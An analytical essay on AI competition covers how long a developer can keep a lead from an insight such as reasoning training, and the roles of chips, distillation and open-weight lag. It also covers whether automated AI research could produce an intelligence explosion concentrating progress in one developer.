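DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1 and about six weeks after o1's full release. The next day, The Decoder reported on a competing model from another Chinese company in *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025). *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple method much like DeepSeek's. Both measure each solution against the average reward and do without tree search or process supervision. Moonshot's method also penalises long answers to save money.

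DeepSeek and Moonshot had some help from o1's announcement, which mentioned reinforcement learning and chains of thought and included charts showing that scores rose smoothly with more training and more time to think. The thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, 2024), on a chat site for users of the proof checker Lean, suggests how much experts could infer. Seven minutes after Floris van Doorn posted the link, Jason Rute wrote that the approach resembled what already worked in automated theorem proving, a combination of search and self-improvement through reinforcement learning. Rute was right about the reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't need the search.

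OpenAI withheld the raw chains of thought, giving competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek's results suggest that this was sensible, because a stronger model's reasoning was much more useful to a developer with a small model than knowing the method. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples generated with R1 scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47.0% for one trained by reinforcement learning.

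It is harder to say whether DeepSeek benefited from OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek reports that it did not deliberately use them in pretraining, but that some web pages in its data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It ran the test on Qwen2-Math-7B to address this, because Alibaba released that model in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. The test shows that the method can work without o1's outputs, but Qwen2-Math-7B may still have been trained on answers from earlier OpenAI models, and it improved much less than R1-Zero.

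DeepSeek's description could also mean that it ran this test before o1 came out. If so, DeepSeek already had the method, and learned from o1 mainly that the method was worth more compute. Epoch AI mentions an even earlier R1, which was built on DeepSeek's previous base model and helped train V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024.

### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers still disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. Much of the evidence comes from giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a model without this training has a 2% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. In 64 attempts, it has a 73% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^64). A model with the training might solve 70% of the problems every time and the rest never, which would make it far better with one attempt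 but slightly worse with 64.

Real models often show this pattern. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), base models catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning when given enough attempts, and they already check their work and backtrack some of the time. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model reliably produce solutions it could already find. The paper's subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", suggests that reinforcement learning also adds something small at the points that matter.

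*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training gives models new abilities. In its experiments, models did better than before training, even when allowed many attempts per problem. The paper attributes this to greater reliability at simple steps the models could already do sometimes, which lets them combine those steps into solutions they could not find before. If a problem takes 100 steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time, it will succeed about twice in ten billion attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. Without learning any new step, the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

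This makes part of the dispute a matter of wording, but it still affects how one divides the credit. If training only draws out abilities a model already has, much of the credit for the tenfold gain belongs to the many contributions to pretraining, and the gain should stop growing once the model is fully reliable. If models can keep building longer solutions from more reliable steps, the gain can continue well beyond that point. The many-attempts test provides little evidence about which view is right for long problems, since nobody can run ten billion attempts. It also overstates the base model's practical ability, because one right answer among 64 helps only a user who can recognise it.

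### How much was one insight

Steven Byrnes estimated that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Reasoning training produced a gain of about the same size within a few months, although Ho and Berg measured it on tests that suit this kind of training. People who expect AI to advance through large, simple ideas have good reason to cite reasoning training, because it worked across mathematics, programming and science and was simpler than many of the methods researchers had been trying.

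The later gains are harder to credit to the idea. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. Ho and Berg thought o3 might have had a newer base, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also reports that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5.

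That work was expensive and piecemeal. More than 35 companies formed to sell practice tasks and environments. A copy of one website cost about $20,000, and OpenAI bought hundreds. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the software site GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training compute to estimate how fast these methods have improved. Nobody can therefore say how much of the progress after o1 came from the original idea and how much from the tasks and chips developers added.

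The four-month gap understates OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI must have had the method working for some time before it announced o1. If OpenAI had used o1 only internally, its rivals would not have seen the announcement or the charts, and they might have taken longer to put serious compute into the idea. However, DeepSeek's early experiments suggest that at least one rival was close.

Strong base models probably explain why several companies succeeded so close together. An idea that works only on strong models becomes useful to each developer around when its models are strong enough. By late 2024 DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Google all had such models. If OpenAI's base models had been two years ahead of theirs, it could have published its whole training method in September 2024 and still kept most of its lead.

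## Whether one developer can keep an advantage from an insight

A developer can hold on to the benefit of an insight by keeping the idea secret from rivals. It can also keep much of the benefit after the idea gets out, if using the idea takes chips or data that rivals don't have.

A lasting lead may still be too small to give a developer control of anything beyond a market. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower or outcompete all others combined, which is a high bar. If one developer has ten times the effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) of each of ten rivals, the rivals together have as much as the leader. They would struggle to pool it, but they could share methods, merge, or ask their governments for help. A tenfold lead could still be decisive if it took the leader past a threshold as important as the one crossed with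 the atomic bomb.

### Having the idea but not the chips

Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable but cannot fully replace it. The transformer and compute are complements, because the transformer's advantage over older networks grew as developers used more compute.

Chinese data centres help show how large an insight would have to be to make up for a shortage of chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. A developer with all of Horinger would need methods about 14 times as efficient (1/0.07) to match a rival with all of Colossus 2. By comparison, the transformer was only a few times as efficient as the best alternatives in 2017.

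The task is harder if the gain from an idea grows with compute. Suppose it grows in proportion to compute to the power 0.39, as the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM did. With 14 times as much compute, the gain is then 14^0.39, or 2.8, times as large. An idea that multiplies effective compute by 14 at Colossus 2 would multiply it by only 5 at Horinger, so the developer at Horinger would have about a third of its rival's effective compute even if the rival never learned the idea. To match its rival, it would need an idea that gives a 39-fold gain at Colossus 2.

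If the rival learns the idea, the discoverer may end up further behind than before. With a fourteenth of the rival's compute, the discoverer has a reducible loss 19% higher than the rival's when both use LSTMs (14^0.067 = 1.19) and 28% higher when both use modern transformers (14^0.093 = 1.28).

Some advances could narrow the gap between richer and poorer developers. Patel and Han suspected, for example, that careful filtering of training text matters most for small models. But an advance can also be worth more to a developer with more data. If somebody found a way for models to learn on the job, the company with the most users would presumably gain the most, because its models would have the most experience to learn from.

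Chips also limit what a developer can earn from a good model. Shen (2026) reported in July that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model because it didn't have enough compute to meet demand (*Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

### Compute and company methods in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from its developer's own methods. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fitted this equation:

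ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The term δ represents progress shared by the whole field and depends on the release period, ν varies by developer, and ε is what remains for the individual model. The fit gives β = 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score from 50% to about 69%. Dividing δ, ν or ε by β converts it into powers of ten of compute. For example, Microsoft's ν of 1.41 means that its models did as well as those of small developers that used about 60 times as much compute.

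Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to compute. The top score rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while training compute grew almost 5,000-fold. Shared progress over the same period was worth a factor of 7.5.

Methods matter much more below the frontier. Developers' compute efficiency differed by up to 61-fold, mostly among smaller models. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, even after adjusting for release date, so a company's methods don't benefit all its models equally.

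The 61-fold figure probably overstates how much secret insights contributed. Microsoft and Nvidia, which had the highest efficiency, both used larger models to make small ones. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text from larger models, and Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training it to imitate the original. The equation counts only the small model's own training compute, so its estimate of how much the developer's methods helped includes some of the larger model's contribution.

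The estimates for the leading closed developers are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. OpenAI's coefficient implies that it was about 10 times as efficient as small developers, but the margin of error runs from roughly 0.2 to 550 times. This is partly because outsiders have to guess how much compute OpenAI's models used. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed amount, growth in compute would no longer account for the whole rise in the top score. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these guesses, compute was still the largest factor.

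The 80–90% figure mainly helps explain why 2025 models beat 2023 models, not why one developer is ahead of another at a given time. If two developers have equally large clusters, a threefold advantage in methods is enough to put one ahead.

The data also end in early 2025 and come mainly from one benchmark, although a maths test gave similar results. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use on each answer. When they added ten reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended less on compute. The best models now all reason before answering, so the study may understate how much methods matter today.

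### How rivals learn an insight

Insights can reach rivals in at least six ways:

| Route | What the rival gets | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The method, often with code | Settings that the paper leaves out |
| Staff moves | The method and experience of using it | The old employer's data |
| A competitor's product | Proof that something works, and some hints | The method itself |
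| Distillation | A stronger model's answers to learn from | The method that produced the stronger model |
| Theft | Code, documents or a finished model | People who know how to develop them further |
| Independent discovery | The method | The time the first discoverer gained |

AlexNet and the transformer spread through published papers. Rivals released models similar to OpenAI's o1 within months, after seeing little more than the product and a few charts.

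A company can stop publishing its research, but it has less control over whether its staff take ideas to competitors. Courts in California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, generally refuse to enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Someone who leaves can take one big idea, such as the central lesson of reasoning training, much more easily than a thousand small adjustments. A lead made up of small improvements may therefore last longer.

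Stealing the files themselves gets around that difficulty. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing hundreds of files about the company's AI supercomputers. But a thief who takes a finished model gets only that model, and falls behind again when the victim trains the next one.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with little compute to become more efficient: invent better methods, copy other people's, or train on a rival's outputs. The last two help it catch up, but only the first gives it a chance of taking the lead.

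### The lag of open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The time these models take to match the best closed models roughly measures how long an advantage lasts.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each major open-weight model came out after the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

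*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap on those whose questions are private. Other estimates fall in between:

| Source | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Its index of many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | The same index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
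| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a combined index | 3 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 6 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can't train for questions they haven't seen. The choice of test also affects how long o1's lead seems to have lasted. DeepSeek matched o1's mathematics score in about four months, but according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models had not caught up with o1 on a different set of tasks after eleven months.

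We can convert these lags very roughly into compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows about 4.1-fold a year, and Epoch AI's best guess for software progress is tenfold a year. Multiplying the two gives 41-fold annual growth in effective compute. At that rate, a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 3.4-fold in effective compute, and a nine-month lag to about 16-fold.

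Even the larger figure measures only the lead over models that anyone can download. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google taking turns in the lead in September and October 2026. None of them was close to outcompeting the other two combined.

### Copying from a rival's answers

Patel thinks the lag is short because rivals can train on a leading model's answers. This is called distillation, and it can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's BERT model that kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. But the saving applies only to reproducing abilities that an existing model already has.

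*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* says developers collect around a million prompts with high-quality answers, including the reasoning that closed models are supposed to hide. It suggests this helps most when a developer starts on a new subject, such as a set of physics problems on which American models were far ahead.

*AI Distillation Explained* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using 24,000 fake accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. Within the same two weeks, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American models, and Google reported a campaign of 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning.

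American companies then strengthened their defences, which partially tests Patel's explanation. If followers depend on copied answers, they should slow down when they can't copy them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

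Moonshot did not slow down in the same way. After the defences were in place, it released K3.1 Pro, which was closer to the frontier than K3 had been. 佘 reports that Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own work on network design, including a new optimiser and a hybrid form of attention.

A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but published no proof. According to *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that only 37 days separated the two releases, too few to train such a model. This is a good answer to the charge that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Claude's outputs, but a weaker one to the charge that it used them to finish a model it had already pretrained. Post-training can be quick, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero run took little more than eight days.

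Distillation therefore seems to matter a lot to some followers, but it's probably not the only thing keeping them close to the leaders. Ideas also travel in the other direction. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that Western developers can legally learn from Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi, although OpenAI and Anthropic don't let others use their models' outputs this way.

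### Secrets and unreleased models

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that secret insights could give developers a lasting advantage. He wrote that the leading American developers were working out the key methods for general AI in private, and that these secrets could be worth as much as having a computing cluster perhaps ten or more times larger. He also thought the companies guarded them badly.

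Whether a company could gain a tenfold advantage from better methods depends on how fast software improves and how long the company can keep those methods to itself. It would need to stay one year ahead if software improved tenfold a year, or about two years ahead if software improved threefold a year.

Both calculations assume that a year of measured progress consists of ideas a company could hide. Much of it may instead come from better data, or from old ideas, such as the transformer, that become more valuable as everyone's compute grows. In that case, a company that hid all its new methods for a year would have much less than a tenfold advantage, unless one of them was as important as the transformer.

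Aschenbrenner was right that the leading companies had become more secretive, so a rival can no longer expect to learn about the next large insight from a conference paper. Google published the transformer along with its code, but OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method.

Companies can also use a model before they release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, so his figures could understate the real lag. Followers also delay their releases, so the error depends only on how much longer leaders wait than followers do. If leaders hold their models for seven months and followers for two, a three-month lag between public releases means a real lag of eight months.

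Mertens and colleagues partly support Aschenbrenner, concluding that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. But they also think no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. A secret method can help a developer as much as a larger cluster would, but only if the developer already has enough compute to exploit it.

### Losing access to foreign chips

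China's shortage of chips is the clearest current case of developers with strong methods and too little compute. The 14-fold gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 is uncertain. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images of Horinger, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They estimated that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the gap could be from 8-fold to 31-fold.

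Comparing countries also gives a different result from comparing the largest sites. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, only 2.3 times as much. China's shortage of chips is much worse than its shortage of buildings and power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. A major obstacle is the shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

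Chinese developers have made up much of the difference by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) estimates this foreign capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for large-scale access of this kind.

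Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses foreign compute entirely. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027 for the same reason.

Longer intervals between releases would widen the gap even if each new model arrived as close to the frontier as before. A model that starts three months behind falls about another month behind each month until its developer releases a successor. Moonshot's lag would average about six months if it released a model every six months, and about nine if it released one every year. On the yearly schedule, the lag would reach about fifteen months just before each new release.

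The shortage also gives Chinese developers more reason to look for efficient methods. Z.AI says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is right, the design lets a model perform as well as one three or four times its size, which is a large gain from one change but well short of 14-fold. American developers can also use the design if they learn how it works.

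## Automated AI research and progress concentrated in one developer

Hanson doubts that one developer could get far ahead, because AI needs thousands of small improvements and the people who find them work for many different organisations. Automated research could let one developer find most of these improvements itself. A developer whose AI agents can do research has as many researchers as its chips can run. If it ran ten thousand, it might find most of the improvements and keep them secret. Progress would still be as granular as Hanson expects, but one developer could get as far ahead as in Yudkowsky's scenario.

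*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives an early example of AI making a small improvement to AI training. AlphaEvolve, an agent built by Google DeepMind, found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%. About 230 gains of that size would make training ten times faster. At the nanoGPT speedrun's rate of about 16 hours of human work per 1% gain, one person working full-time would need nearly two years to find them all. A thousand agents working at human speed would need less than four hours if they could work in parallel with no loss of efficiency.

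The agents would duplicate work, and many small gains overlap or disappear in larger models. But even at a hundredth of that speed, the agents would finish in about fifteen days. Secrets might also be easier to keep, since agents don't leave to join a competitor, but anyone who stole the model would get the whole research staff at once.

Rivals will have agents too, so the lead depends on how many more improvements the leader finds than they do. If its agents find 80 improvements of 5% while a rival's find 60, it leads by a factor of 1.05^20, or about 2.7. If only 100 improvements exist, the leader runs out first and the rival catches up. The lead can therefore keep growing only if there are many improvements to find, and it grows much faster if the pace of research keeps rising.

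### The returns to research

Whether the pace keeps rising depends on r, the returns to software research. Epoch AI defines r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If doubling that effort makes software four times as efficient, r is 2.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers. Let E be all the research done so far, S the efficiency of software, and k a constant that depends on the number of chips. In suitable units:

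S = E^r

dE/dt = kS

The proportional growth rate of research is kS/E, which equals k·E^(r−1). If r is above 1, this rate rises as research accumulates, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than new AI researchers arrive, and progress slows. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the rest go like this:

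| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten, a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 58 months | 18 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.5 | 3.2 months | 15 days | 17 months |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 5 days | 13 months |

For any r above 1, the equations give infinite efficiency at a finite date, which cannot happen. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth of this kind is harder to get than models borrowed from economics suggest, and that progress can be faster than exponential without it. It also stresses how long each pass through the feedback loop takes. A doubling in five days is plausible only if agents can turn a discovery into better agents within days. If that takes a two-month training run, the old agents have to keep working until it finishes.

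### What a lead of months is worth

Faster progress also strengthens Kokotajlo's argument that a gradual takeoff can still give one developer a decisive advantage, because a lead of a few months becomes a larger gap in software efficiency. Suppose two developers have equal resources and an r of 1.5, but one is three months behind. At the start, the leader's software is about 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's. By the time the leader's efficiency has doubled ten times, the follower's has doubled only about six times, and the gap is 17-fold. If r were 1, the gap would stay at 1.7-fold.

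An advantage in chips can matter more than a head start. If two developers start with equally efficient software but one has half the chips, its k is half as large and each doubling of efficiency takes it twice as long. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, its software is about 170 times as efficient as its rival's. Whitfill and Wu quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei making the general point that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

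These calculations assume the follower learns nothing from the leader. Rivals now usually catch up within months, partly by copying, and agents could speed up copying as well. If research and copying both became ten times faster, a three-month lag would shrink to nine days, but the leader's advantage in capability would stay the same size. Kokotajlo's point therefore depends on the leader's research speeding up more than the spread of its ideas to rivals. A leader could achieve this by using its best agents internally and releasing nothing rivals could learn from.

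### Estimates near the threshold

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error, because the data on both research effort and its results are poor.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that a typical calculation of r uses only two growth rates. If growth has been steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency roughly tripled each year for language models, and the numbers of staff and chips also roughly tripled, so r is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

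Two corrections would move this figure in opposite directions. In Epoch AI's review, Anson Ho now prefers an estimate of tenfold annual progress in software, which would raise r to ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. But some of that progress came from training ever larger models, which a developer with a fixed stock of chips can't keep doing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that software might improve only half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r to about 1.05.

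The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is almost the same but uses a different method. Tadepalli objects to models that treat research effort as one quantity. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead distinguishes between efficiency, which determines how much research a developer gets from each chip, and capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. A developer needs both, because more copies of an AI don't help much while people still have to do some of the work, and neither does an AI that can do every task if there are too few copies of it.

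Each of the two has its own returns, and whether progress accelerates depends on the lower one. Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled every four to seven months.

| Type of progress | Estimated returns | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
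| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. We would therefore learn more from better measurements of efficiency than from better measurements of anything else in the model. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments or training, so the 49% leaves out the most common reason for expecting no explosion.

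### Too few chips for experiments

Testing a new training method requires training models, so a thousand times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips can't run a thousand times as many experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. If L is research labour, K is compute for experiments, and both have equal weight, a standard formula for research output is:

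output = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 2/(1/K + 1/L). If K and L both start at 1 and only L grows, output rises from 1 towards 2 and never passes it. Unlimited researchers would at most double the pace of research. Other values of σ give very different results:

| σ | Ten times the researchers | A hundred times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
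| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Both sides tend to argue about whether σ is above or below 1, because that determines whether output has a ceiling. But a ceiling of 512 times the initial output still leaves room for enormous changes, though a hundredfold increase in researchers would multiply output by only 7.5.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages in that time. If firms responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. In their basic model, σ was 2.58, which implies that a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

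They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, so experiments get more expensive as models grow. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions depending on what counts as an experiment.

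The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most firms' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for 2024, in which OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly off if it changed.

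Past innovations suggest that individual experiments need not be large. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute behind 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount of compute, mostly because they did the same calculation more efficiently and so could be tested without a full training run.

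Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers introducing these methods. This leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model, which can take the most compute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Among the innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used also grew 2.5-fold a year. Barnett's figures are good evidence that a developer with few chips can have a valuable idea, but weak evidence that it can search through thousands of ideas and pick out the ones that will work at the frontier.

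People, as well as chips, can be a bottleneck in research. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks, some of which machines can do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, AI that became infinitely good at half of them would make research four times as fast for the same budget. If AI became infinitely good at 90% of them, the remaining 10% would still limit the speedup to a hundredfold.

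A shortage of compute for experiments would slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't necessarily stop one developer from pulling ahead. If agents are plentiful and experiments are scarce, the developer that can run the most experiments makes the most progress. Its lead would come from its chips, so rivals with equally good agents could still be unable to catch up.

### Data limits and scale-dependent methods

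Data might run short too. Forethought's paper on data bottlenecks grants that AI progress has relied on a growing supply of text and expert demonstrations, but argues that forecasts of an explosion don't depend on that growth continuing. Better software achieves the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse data across many experiments.

Forethought takes two other problems more seriously. Developers have improved their data largely by bringing it closer to what human experts can produce, so once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. AI may also be worse at using its own inventions than ours, because models learned about the transformer from millions of explanations and programs that a new method won't have at first. Forethought expects both problems to slow every stage of progress by a similar proportion. If every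 stage takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data limits made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

This argument is persuasive about acceleration, but a uniform slowdown is an assumption. If good examples became steadily harder to make as AI improved, later steps would be delayed more than earlier ones. A delay could also weaken the case for one developer's dominance, because rivals would have more time to copy the leader.

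Forethought worries more about improvements whose value grows with compute, as the transformer's did. By Forethought's earlier figures, efficiency doubled only about half as often for developers who stayed at 10^18 FLOPs. If future methods behave the same way, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips will find much smaller efficiency gains than past trends suggest.

The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. If each level of compute makes new methods worth using, and an explosion begins after developers have built much larger clusters, there could be many useful methods that nobody has yet had the compute to test. The past rate of discovery at 10^18 FLOPs would then be a poor guide to what is available at 10^32. Forethought leaves the question open. Ho leans towards thinking that compute bottlenecks are strong, but still gives about a 15% chance of something as extreme as a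 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

### What AI did for its developers in 2026

AI companies now publish figures on how much their own systems help with research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several:

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times as many |
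| Anthropic | Staff's own estimate of their speed-up from Claude, April 2026 | About fourfold |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used by internal coding AI, over six months to July 2026 | 100 times as large |
| METR | Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain | 1.4-fold to twofold |

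None of these figures measures research progress directly. Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean making eight times as many useful discoveries, and people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. The rise in the share of OpenAI's computing used by its agents is harder to dismiss than a survey, because it shows that the company thinks they are worth a lot more of its chips than before.

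The same paper uses the fourfold figure to check whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. It measures AI ability with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The paper calculates that self-sustaining acceleration would require about 15% per point, which would have made researchers more than nine times as productive over the same 16 points. By this measure, AI does not yet raise productivity enough, and the true gain is probably below 9% per point because the fourfold figure is probably too high. But an average since early 2025 can hide a recent rise, and according to the paper, the gain per point has probably been growing.

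Agents seem to be best at work that produces small improvements. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. The paper predicts that agents will help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a model run faster, and least with new network designs, which are expensive to test. This could produce only a short burst of progress. If two necessary processes cost the same and agents make one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half, and there is little more to gain until agents can improve the other process.

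### Two developers, one large insight

AI has also found an insight as large as any in this debate. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof that a computer had checked. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

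Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month. The paper reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

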